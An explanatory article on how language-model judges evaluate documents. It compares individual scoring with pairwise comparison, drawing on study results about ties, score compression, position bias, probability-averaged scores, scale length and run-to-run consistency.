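# Individual scoring versus pairwise comparison when a language model judges documents

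## What are the two ways of asking a language model to judge a document?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. An LLM judge is an LLM instructed to assess the quality of a document, such as a chatbot's answer, a school essay or a legal memo. Developers use LLM judges to rank competing AI systems and to pick the best of several drafts. There are two main ways to ask for a judgement. In individual scoring, also called pointwise or absolute scoring, the judge sees one document and gives it a score. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two documents and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed.

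The main argument for LLM judges is that they are faster and cheaper than human readers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, treated human readers as the gold standard but found them too slow and expensive for routine use. Older automatic measures count the words that a text shares with a reference answer, which works badly when a question has many good answers. An LLM judge needs no reference answer, and it can explain its verdict. In the same paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

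### One prompt of each kind

Suppose that two consultants have each written a report on whether a town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The first report is four pages long and works out what the charging depot will cost. The second is twelve pages long, reads more smoothly and leaves the depot out. An individual-scoring prompt might run like this:

> Below is a report on whether a town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. Rate its quality from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). Reply with the number only.

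The judge gets this prompt twice, once with each report, and neither run carries any information about the other. The result is a pair of numbers, say 7 and 8, or 8 and 8. The pairwise prompt goes out once, with both reports attached:

> Below are two reports, A and B, on whether a town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. Which report is better? Reply A, B or TIE.

In a pairwise comparison, the model picks one report as better but doesn't rate the quality of either, so both could be unfit to show the town council. Scoring each report individually does rate its quality, and also ranks the two unless their scores are equal.

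Prompts used in practice are a little longer. Zheng and colleagues ask the judge to give a short explanation first and to consider six qualities, including accuracy, depth and level of detail. In their pairwise prompt, they also tell the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks for just a whole number from 0 to 100 when scoring individually, or for A, B or TIE when comparing, with ties reserved for responses the judge cannot tell apart.

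A tie is either two equal individual scores or a pairwise verdict that neither document is better. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a document because of its place in the prompt. The usual guard against it is an order swap, which means running the comparison twice, with the documents in reverse order the second time, and combining the results.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) shows how much the choice of format can matter. It tests whether judges can tell when a chatbot makes appropriate use of what it knows about a user. Five models judged 403 pairs, each containing a right response and a flawed one. When the models scored each response individually from 1 to 5, the right response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. The flawed response scored higher in only about 1%, so nearly all the failures were ties. Pairwise comparison picked the right response 89.0% of the time.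 Individual scoring would have picked it about 81% of the time if ties had been broken at random.

### Format, criteria and output

Writing a judging prompt involves three separate decisions, which people often conflate. The first is the format, meaning how many documents the judge sees. The second is the criteria, which can be a rubric (a written list of what to look for, with or without points) or an overall impression. The third is the output, which is either a number or a choice.

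A judge can use a rubric whether it scores documents individually or compares them in pairs. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, added rubrics to a pairwise prompt for small models of the Qwen 3 family. The largest model's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 95.3% on safety questions but fell from 95.1% to 93.2% on ordinary chat. The format and the output stayed the same, so these changes came from the added criteria alone.

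A judge can also see two documents and score both. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tried three arrangements on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. Ties earned half a point. When the judges explained themselves before answering, GPT-4o reached 85.1% by scoring the answers separately, 86.7% by scoring both in one prompt and 88.4% by choosing between them. The figures for the much smaller Mistral-7B were 60.4%, 67.3% and 56.3%. Seeing both answers raised the small model's score by seven points, but choosing between them instead of scoring them lowered it by eleven. Many experiments compare only scoring one document with choosing between two, which changes both what the judge sees and what it has to produce, so they can't show which change mattered.

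*MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like chatbot responses sound in 47 languages, varied only whether judges saw one response or two in each prompt. The judges graded each response on a five-point scale in both formats. Grading two together raised accuracy at predicting human preferences by up to 18.0%. Adding three graded examples to the one-response prompt produced little of that gain, which suggests that seeing another answer to the same question helps a judge more than seeing samples of good and bad work.

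Scores convert easily into pairwise choices, since the higher score wins. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a dataset of questions about European financial regulation, builds its preference data this way. Three models score each answer individually, and a pair of answers stays in the data only if all three score the same answer higher, at least one of them by 1.5 points or more. Of 2,134 questions, 359 passed. Converting choices into scores is harder because it takes many comparisons and a statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model.

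### Origins in psychology and education

The problem of getting numbers out of choices is much older than language models. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a solution for qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone's starting point was that people are inconsistent. The same specimen makes a slightly better impression on one occasion than on another, and these impressions form a bell curve around a typical value S, with a spread σ. When an observer compares two specimens, the one that makes the better impression at that moment wins. Specimens of nearly equal quality will trade wins, so the proportion of wins reveals the distance between them:

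S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the proportion of comparisons the first specimen wins, converted into standard deviations of a bell curve, and r is the correlation between the two momentary errors. In the simplest case, where both spreads equal σ and r is zero, the distance between the specimens is 1.41 times x₁₂, in units of σ. If the first specimen wins 84% of the time, x₁₂ is about 1 and the specimens are about 1.41σ apart.

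The term r covers two effects that matter for any judge. An observer in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, which makes r positive, and the shared error largely cancels out when the two are compared. Contrast makes r negative, because an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, and this exaggerates the difference between them. Thurstone thought it safe to set r to zero for handwriting.

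Later writers credit Thurstone with a broader claim, that people are consistent when they compare two things and inconsistent when they rate one alone. *Comparative judgement in education research* (2023), for example, gives the plausible reason that a lenient marker can give high marks to everything, but in a comparison can only pick A or B. But Thurstone's 1927 paper is about how to build a scale from comparisons, and it doesn't test whether people compare more consistently than they rate. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, found that supporters of the claim rarely cite anything beyond Thurstone and a later psychologist, Donald Laming. Laming did think people compare better than they rate, but he thought they were bad at both. Kelly and colleagues add that Thurstone worked with things people can take in almost at a glance.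 Long essays are harder to compare because the reader has to remember the first while reading the second.

Schools adopted the method anyway, calling it comparative judgement. Teachers or examiners each compare many pairs of scripts, picking the better one in each pair, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, presented this as close to how people judged work before marking existed. By Pollitt's account, marking is little more than two centuries old, and universities introduced it mainly to cope with rising student numbers. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97 out of 1, which is very high. Kelly and colleagues point out, however, that comparative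 judgement gives each script many readings, while ordinary marking gives it one or two. They also cite evidence that choosing each new pair based on earlier verdicts, as this study did, can inflate the figure. England's exam regulator tried marking, ranking and paired comparison in its *Marking reliability studies 2017* and found no method definitively the best.

Researchers began using both formats with language models at the same time. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots, and had GPT-4 judge the answers both ways. They expected individual scores to miss subtle differences and to shift more when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, so 20 reports make 190 pairs. They chose individual scoring for the MT-Bench score itself because it was simpler.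 A year later, Kim and Jo (2024) applied the classroom method directly to a language model in *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?*. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with human raters, GPT-4 reached 0.567 when it scored student essays with a rubric and 0.674 when it compared them. The test sets had only about 30 essays for each trait.

Both formats are still in use, and the arguments for them conflict. *FinRegQA-EU* argues that individual scoring is more reliable for qualities that come in degrees and avoids position bias. The practitioners' guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* recommends pairwise comparison as more reliable for subjective qualities such as tone and persuasiveness, and individual scoring for checks such as whether a summary is faithful to its source.

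### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different judges, give the same answer. Validity is how far a measurement tracks the quality it should measure. If ten judges all prefer the twelve-page bus report to the other because it is longer, and would do so again tomorrow, their judgments are reliable. But they are not valid, because the council needed to know what the depot would cost, and a report's length doesn't show whether it answers that.

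Something similar happens with people. Kelly and colleagues describe a study by McMahon and Jones in which students and teachers separately compared pupils' accounts of a chemistry experiment. The students' scale had a reliability of 0.893 and the teachers' had 0.874, but the students rewarded factual recall while the teachers rewarded scientific explanation.

LLM judges can hold their verdicts steady yet miss small changes in the quality they are judging. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with edits that either preserved that quality or changed it slightly. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts after the first kind of edit, but only 0.319 for changing them after the second. A high steadiness score doesn't show that a judge notices changes in quality, since a program that always replied "A" would score perfectly.

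Reliability is worth checking first, since a judge whose answers are mostly noise cannot measure anything. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) requires a judge to give stable results under small changes to the prompt before it is compared with human readers.

### Agreement rate and rank correlation

Researchers usually test validity by comparing the judge with human experts, and they have two common measures for it. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which judge and human give the same verdict. It suits pairwise comparison, but individual scores fit too once they have become wins, losses and ties. The figures from Zheng and colleagues for the first question of each MT-Bench conversation show how much depends on the ties:

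| Who is compared | Agreement, ties counted | Agreement, ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and human experts | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (individual scores) and human experts | 60% | 85% |
| Human experts with each other | 63% | 81% |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% |

A pairwise verdict that changed after the order swap counts as a tie here. Without ties, the two formats look equally good, but that column covers only 859 of 1,343 cases for pairwise comparison and 739 of 1,280 for individual scores. Leaving out ties means that a format isn't penalized for the cases it failed to decide, and individual scoring had more of them.

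Raw agreement also makes a judge look better than it is, because guessing gets half of the two-way verdicts right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For example, 85% agreement with a chance level of 50% gives a kappa of 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.70. Across the 21 judge models in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than the chance-corrected figure.

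Rank correlation is the natural measure for scores. It compares the judge's ranking of a set of documents with the experts' ranking, and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose that an expert ranks five reports and the judge swaps only the top two. Nine of the ten pairs match, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. Without ties, tau is the agreement rate over all pairs, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Spearman's rho is based on how far apart each document's two ranks are, and is 0.9 for the same example. Some audits, such as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), report accuracy, kappa and Spearman's rho together.

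Neither rank correlation measures whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. If a judge gave every report three points more than an expert did, the correlation would still be 1, so a high correlation is not evidence that the judge's 7 means the same as an expert's 7.

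## Why do individual scores bunch together, and what does that cost?

On a scale of 0 to 100, an LLM judge can give 101 different scores, but in practice it gives the same few repeatedly. Documents of different quality therefore often get the same score, a problem called score compression. If both bus reports get an 85, the town council learns that the judge rated both highly, but it can't use the scores to choose between them.

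### How judges use a scale

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 chatbot answers, about four for each of 4,000 questions. On the 0–100 scale, no judge used more than 37 of the 101 values. Multiples of five made up 75% of one judge's scores and almost 100% of another's. Even the number of values used overstates how finely the judges distinguish answers, because a score that appears once counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore also calculated one divided by the probability that two random answers get the same score. A judge that spread its scores evenly over ten values would get a 10. The result was 7 to 10 for the 0–100 scale and 3 to 4 for a 1–5 scale, so twenty times as many values gave only two to three times the resolution.

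Many judges also score high. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 12 judges score a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 questions on a 1–10 scale. The preferred answers often got more than 8, but some of the strongest judges gave even the rejected answers 7 to 8 on average. Girrbach and colleagues think this happens because most answers look good when there is nothing to compare them with. Some judges are much more prone to scoring high than others. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 judges scored most solutions to research-level mathematics problems close to 10 on a 1–10 scale, while two GPT-OSS judges spread the same solutions over most of the range.

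Compared with human graders, judges can score weak work too high and strong work too low. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) covers 977 essays, scored from 0 to 1000, from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. Chance explains some of this, because an essay with a very high score often had a generous grader, and a second reader would probably score it lower. But chance doesn't seem to explain all of it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when the human grade of an essay rose by one point, the judge's score rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points. If the judge were only as noisy as one human grader, its score would have risen by more than 0.50.

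A narrow range produces ties because judges usually round their scores. Suppose a judge gives only whole numbers, and its score before rounding rises by 0.4 for each point of real quality. Two essays one point apart in quality are 0.4 apart before rounding, so they get different scores only about 40% of the time. They have to be at least 2.5 points apart for their scores to be sure to differ. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) also argues, about academic articles, that the narrower a judge's range is, the larger a difference in quality has to be to show up in the scores.

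### What ties cost

Ties do the most damage when a developer generates several answers to one question and relies on the judge to pick the best, which is known as best-of-n selection. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg gives an example with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first. If the judge gives all four the same score, the pick is random, and its expected quality is the average:

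(0.90 + 0.70 + 0.69 + 0.68) / 4 ≈ 0.74

The developer has paid for four judgements and done no better than by choosing at random. If the judge ties only the first two answers at the top, less quality is lost, and the expected quality is 0.80.

Landesberg measures this cost with the recovery rate, which is the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the judge captures:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick)

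In the example, the four-way tie has a recovery of zero, and the two-way tie has a recovery of about 37%.

The main experiment used 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models and vote on the answers. Each question had four answers from Meta's Llama models, and each answer had a reference score for quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the answers, scoring each one individually from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 distinct values and gave tied scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same question, compared with 16% for the reference scores. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time and recovered 21.0% of the possible gain.

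The usual check, which correlates the judge's scores with the reference scores across all answers, would have missed the problem. That correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept, but among answers to the same question it was only 0.27. The two figures differ because some questions are easier than others. A judge that gave 90 to every answer to an easy question and 40 to every answer to a hard one would track quality well across the whole set, but its scores would be useless for choosing among the answers to any one question. In Landesberg's data, differences between questions accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

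How much is lost to ties depends on the judge and on how similar the candidates are. On a smaller set of 500 questions, individual scoring recovered 69.4% of the possible gain with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 18.6% with Llama-3.3-70B. The answers in the main experiment were also unusually alike, since two of the four came from the same model with the same instructions, and at least two answers shared the top score for 99% of questions. Gondara and colleagues used answers from a wider mix of models, and the top score tied for 40–47% of questions on a 0–100 scale, 60–66% on a 1–5 scale, and 77–78% when the judge could only accept or reject. A few obviously bad documents in a test set can make a weak judge look strong. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each of Landesberg's questions raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better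 at telling the good answers apart.

### How the treatment of ties changes the contest

Pairwise comparison removes most ties, because the judge has to look for a difference. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. Individual scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, and pairwise verdicts tied in 3.9%. Recovery, measured here for a choice between two answers, was 21.1% with individual scores and 61.2% with pairwise comparison. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised the figures for both formats.

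In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same individual score although their reference scores differed. When it compared the two answers directly, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs and agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could often tell the answers apart when it saw them together, even though it had scored them the same individually.

The apparent advantage of pairwise comparison depends on how ties are counted. The table compares these results with those from *PersEvalBench*, which tests whether judges notice when a chatbot misuses what it knows about a user. The whole-number percentages are calculated from the published figures.

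| How ties count | Landesberg, individual | Landesberg, pairwise | *PersEvalBench*, individual | *PersEvalBench*, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 75.2% | 81.1% | 98% | 89.0% |
| As half right | 60.5% | 80.6% | 81% | 89.0% |
| As wrong | 31% | 80% | 63.0% | 89.0% |

In Landesberg's data, pairwise comparison leads by 6 points when ties are excluded and by 20 when they count as half correct. In *PersEvalBench*, pairwise comparison wins by 26 points in the published comparison, which counts ties as errors, but individual scoring wins by 9 when ties are excluded.

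That last figure leaves out the 36% of pairs that tied under individual scoring. If pairwise comparison was also right on 98% of the pairs that individual scoring could separate, it must have been right on about 72% of the tied pairs. That is well above chance, but it suggests the tied pairs were the hard ones.

How to count a tie depends on what happens after it. If software has to pick one of the two documents, it will be right half the time, so a tie should count as half. If a tie sends both documents to a human reader, leaving it out measures the judge's accuracy fairly, as long as the number of ties is also reported. Counting ties as errors makes sense when a tie means the judge missed a flaw it should have caught, but less sense when the two documents may be equally good.

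The standard statistics can hide ties too. Kendall's tau comes in several versions, and the popular tau-b makes an allowance for ties. Suppose that an expert ranks three reports in the order a, b, c, and that a judge which can only accept or reject accepts a and b. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is a tie. The simplest version, tau-a, divides by all three pairs and gives 2/3, or 0.67. Tau-b divides by a smaller number because of the tie:

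2 / √(2 × 3) ≈ 0.82

But anyone using this judge to find the best report would still pick the wrong one half the time. Gondara and colleagues show how misleading tau-b can be. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, accept-or-reject verdicts had a tau-b of 0.55 and the 0–100 scale had 0.52, so the cruder scale looked better. On tau-a, however, accept-or-reject verdicts had only 0.22, while the 0–100 scale had 0.38.

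### Are coarse scores the whole cause?

Landesberg also tested pairwise comparison with four answers to choose from, and the results conflict. The first test used existing pairwise verdicts for 3,741 of the questions. Recovery rose from 20.7% with individual scores to 51.3% with pairwise comparison. But almost none of these questions had verdicts for all six possible pairs, so Landesberg treats the result as exploratory.

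The stricter test compared all six pairs for every question, and individual scoring did better. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, on 100 questions, individual scoring recovered 26.2% of the possible gain, while pairwise comparison recovered 12.3%. With GPT-5, on 40 questions, individual scoring recovered 79.8% and pairwise comparison 68.6%. The pairwise runs also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

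These samples are small, and the results show signs of noise. With both judges, using only four of the six pairs gave slightly better results than using all six. GPT-5's individual scores were also far better here than in the main experiment, so the two tests must differ in more than the format. And with six calls for six pairs, each pair was judged in only one order, so position bias may have made the pairwise verdicts less accurate. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a gain on pairs will carry over to larger sets.

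Landesberg then tested whether coarse scores were the cause by sorting the individual scores into 20 equal bins. The share of tied pairs barely changed, from 65.1% to 65.2%, and recovery stayed at 20.7%. But the judge was already using only about 20 values, so the binning could hardly have made a difference. The result is therefore weak evidence for Landesberg's view that coarse scores are only part of the cause, and a proper test would make the scores finer.

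In another of Landesberg's experiments, the judge scored every answer to 500 questions five times, and the average replaced the single score. Ties for first place fell from 99% of questions to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. When Landesberg instead adjusted the scores for the length of the answer, most judges had fewer ties and recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but the scores then put more pairs in the wrong order. So ties are only part of the problem. A judge that sees one answer at a time also seems to get less information about how good it is relative to the others, and more decimal places can't supply that information.

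### Averaging over token probabilities

A judge's printed score leaves out some of what the model detects in a document. An LLM writes one token (a word, part of a word or a number) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Usually the judge prints the most probable score and discards the other probabilities. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up the results makes use of them all.

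Suppose that a judge reading the first bus report puts a probability of 0.6 on a score of 7 and 0.4 on a score of 8. For the second report, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The printed score is 7 both times, but the averages differ:

first report: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4

second report: 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.1

The tie is gone, and it took no extra calls to the judge.

In their experiments with RewardBench, Wang and colleagues separated seeing two answers from choosing between them. They also tested this method in each format, and averaging was more accurate than the printed answer in 92 of 120 cases. The table gives the judges' accuracy on RewardBench when they answered without giving an explanation first.

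| Format | GPT-4o, printed | GPT-4o, averaged | Llama-3.1-8B, printed | Llama-3.1-8B, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one answer | 84.0% | 88.0% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Scores two together | 87.4% | 87.6% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Chooses between two | 89.7% | 90.5% | 58.9% | 68.6% |

With GPT-4o, averaging helped individual scoring the most, and the lead of pairwise choice shrank from 5.7 points to 2.5. With the much smaller Llama model, averaging helped pairwise choice the most, but it remained well behind individual scoring. Averaging made little difference to accuracy when GPT-4o ranked a longer list of answers at once.

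Nearly all the gain from averaging individual scores came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's printed scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the averaged scores picked the right answer in 72% of those. Guessing would have been right in 50%, so the expected gain is 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 points, close to the 4.0 in the table. On pairs where the printed scores already differed, averaging was about as accurate as the printed scores. So Wang and colleagues recovered information from the ties, whereas Landesberg's repeated scoring recovered little. The difference may be because the RewardBench pairs have a clear winner.

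Averaging over the judge's score probabilities works less well if the judge explains its reasoning first. The explanation usually settles the score, so nearly all the probability falls on one number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical spread of GPT-4o's probabilities around the average was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. For individual scoring on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across the four judges when scores were averaged, but by only 1.4 points when the printed scores were used. Anyone who wants both finer scores and written reasons has to accept a trade-off or request them in separate calls.

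Other tests mostly support averaging. Girrbach and colleagues found that it matched or beat printed 1–10 scores at picking the better of two answers, with gains of up to 5 points, even though they broke ties between printed scores at random. It failed for Prometheus, a model trained for judging, which didn't follow the instruction to reply with only a number. They also asked models whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as its score. This worked for picking the better of two answers but matched human ratings poorly, because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested small judges on tasks such as summarizing and translation, and in most runs their averaged scores ranked the texts more as humans did than their printed scores.

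The method also has practical obstacles. It needs access to the probabilities, which some commercial services provide only in part. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the 20 most likely tokens, though on a 1–5 scale this left out a possible score in fewer than 0.5% of cases. The software also has to find the token that contains the score. In one reply described in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), it was the fourth token, and a judge that explains itself may write other digits first, as in "Step 2". Decimal scores are harder still, because a model may split them across tokens. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) gives the example of 3.8, which may become three tokens (3, a point and 8), so the probabilities for the first token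 are a poor guide to the full score. A short scale of single digits avoids this problem, and averaging still produces decimals.

### Do finer scales help?

A simpler idea is to give the judge more numbers to choose from. When Girrbach and colleagues moved Llama 70B from a 1–5 scale to a 1–10 scale, ties fell from 42.5% of pairs to 27.1%. The share of pairs in the right order rose by 11.1 points and the share in the wrong order by 4.3 points, so the finer scale broke ties correctly a little over 70% of the time. If a tie counts as half correct, accuracy rose from about 71% to 75%.

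Lengthening the scale further helps less. When Wang and colleagues replaced their 9-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's printed scores tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17%, and its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Llama-3.1-8B had fewer ties, but its accuracy there barely changed. With averaged scores, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.7%, and Llama's stayed at 79.3%. These results fit the habit of giving multiples of five, since a longer scale mostly adds numbers that the judge doesn't use.

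Gondara and colleagues found some benefit from finer scales. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the judge, its top-scored answer was also GPT-4's favourite 50.5% of the time with accept-or-reject verdicts, 58.2% on a 1–5 scale and 60.7% on the 0–100 scale. Most of the improvement came from replacing accept-or-reject verdicts with the 1–5 scale. They then trained small models on the answers that each format had selected, and found no reliable difference between the formats. Their test could not detect differences smaller than about 3 to 5 points in win rate, so finer scales may still have a small advantage.

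Fewer ties don't guarantee better agreement with people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured how close the models' scores were to the students', as well as whether both groups put the items in the same order. The scores were closest on the 0–5 scale and furthest apart on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied by task. Both groups could use fractions on every scale, so the result concerns the scale's range and doesn't show that having fewer possible scores is better.

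The scale can also change the score itself. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales and converted the results to a range of 0 to 100. After conversion, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0–5 scale. Rounding to a whole number out of 5 shifts a score by at most 10 points, so it can't explain these differences for the 0–100 scale. Scores changed more on tasks that call for judgement, such as assessing writing, than on tasks with a checkable answer.

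Unusual scales distorted scores the most. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, more than 80% of the scores moved by over 10 points, compared with only 16% on a scale from 6 to 7. This is probably because the judge uses 7 as the top score on both scales, even though a 7 on the first converts to only 80 out of 100.

A longer scale may be more useful when scores are averaged. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined a 100-point scale with averaged scores and measured how often the scores of two answers conflicted with the pairwise verdict on them. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, conflicts fell from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%. But tied scores also counted as a conflict when the pairwise comparison had a winner, so having fewer ties accounts for some of the drop.

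No single scale is best for every judge and dataset. Liu and colleagues tried five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each range was best for at least one. In a follow-up on 24 combinations, they used a sample of texts with human scores to choose a scale and scoring method for each, then tested the choice on new texts. This did better than using averaged scores on a 1–5 or 1–10 scale for every combination.

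## How much do results vary between runs and between judges?

Suppose the two consultants each write a report for ten towns, and several LLM judges score all twenty reports. The scores will vary for reasons unrelated to which consultant is better. Some towns are harder to write about, and some judges are stricter. A judge may also give a different score when it reads the same report again. A judge may also be harsh towards one consultant in particular, perhaps because it marks down short reports and that consultant always writes them.

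A hard town or a strict judge lowers both consultants' scores, so neither changes which consultant scores higher. Random variation between readings averages out over enough reports, but harshness towards one consultant doesn't, because it pushes all of that consultant's scores in the same direction. Most research on LLM judges compares AI systems (each a model with its own instructions) instead of consultants, and uses test questions instead of towns, but the sources of variation are the same.

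### The same judge, asked again

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges on 29 tasks. Each task had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Each judge compared the two answers to each task 50 times and scored each answer individually 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10.

The flip rate is the share of repeated comparisons whose verdict differs from the most common one. If a judge picks one answer 40 times, picks the other 8 times and calls a tie twice, the flip rate is 10 / 50, or 20%. The average across both judges was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. For 28% of the pairs, the flip rate was above 20%. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so the average would probably be lower for a mix of good and bad documents.

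The 13.6% flip rate mixes random variation with position bias, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers on every trial. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly predictable, but each answer would win about half the trials, so the flip rate would be close to 50%. The paper is also inconsistent about whether it counts wins by who wrote the answer or by the answer's place in the prompt. If it counts by place, a judge that always preferred the same answer would seem to flip half the time.

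Some of the randomness comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most probable token. Lowering the temperature to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan thinks the remaining variation comes from how companies run their models, since processing requests in batches can cause small rounding differences.

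Individual scores also varied when a judge scored the same answer repeatedly. The standard deviation was about 0.60 points, so a single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. Yagubyan also calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between answers. It was 58% for GPT-4o-mini and 77% for GPT-4.1-mini, and the rest of the variation was noise.

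The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both judges still picked winners when they compared the answers directly. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise comparison can produce confident verdicts about very small differences.

The judges tended to score one of the two answers to each question slightly higher. If both answers deserved the same score, noise alone would still make the averages of 50 scores each differ by about 0.10 points, but the actual gaps were two to four times as large. Both sets of answers also averaged more than 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for a gap. In Landesberg's experiments, GPT-5 usually chose correctly between answers that it had scored the same, so answers with similar scores can still differ in quality.

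The reliability figures also depend on the answers being judged. Almost all of these answers were good, so their quality varied little, and the same amount of noise made up a larger share of the total variation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a standard reliability coefficient of 0.5223 for the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for a set of verdicts with no errors. The coefficient therefore reflected the set of answers and gave almost no information about the judge.

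### Are stronger judges steadier?

*Reliability without Validity* reports repeated runs of 17 judges on pairwise comparisons at a temperature of zero. Each judge ran three to five times with the answers in each order, and changes caused by the order are counted separately. The table shows how well the runs agreed for five of the judges, measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it can handle more than two sets of verdicts. JudgeBench is a harder set of comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct.

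| Judge | Agreement between runs, MT-Bench | Agreement between runs, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.974 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.896 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.979 |

The three leading models of early 2026 were as steady on the hard comparisons as on the easier ones, while GPT-4o-mini was less steady on the hard ones. But the steadiest judge was Qwen 3 8B, a small model that also had the strongest position bias in the study. The study switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length before answering.

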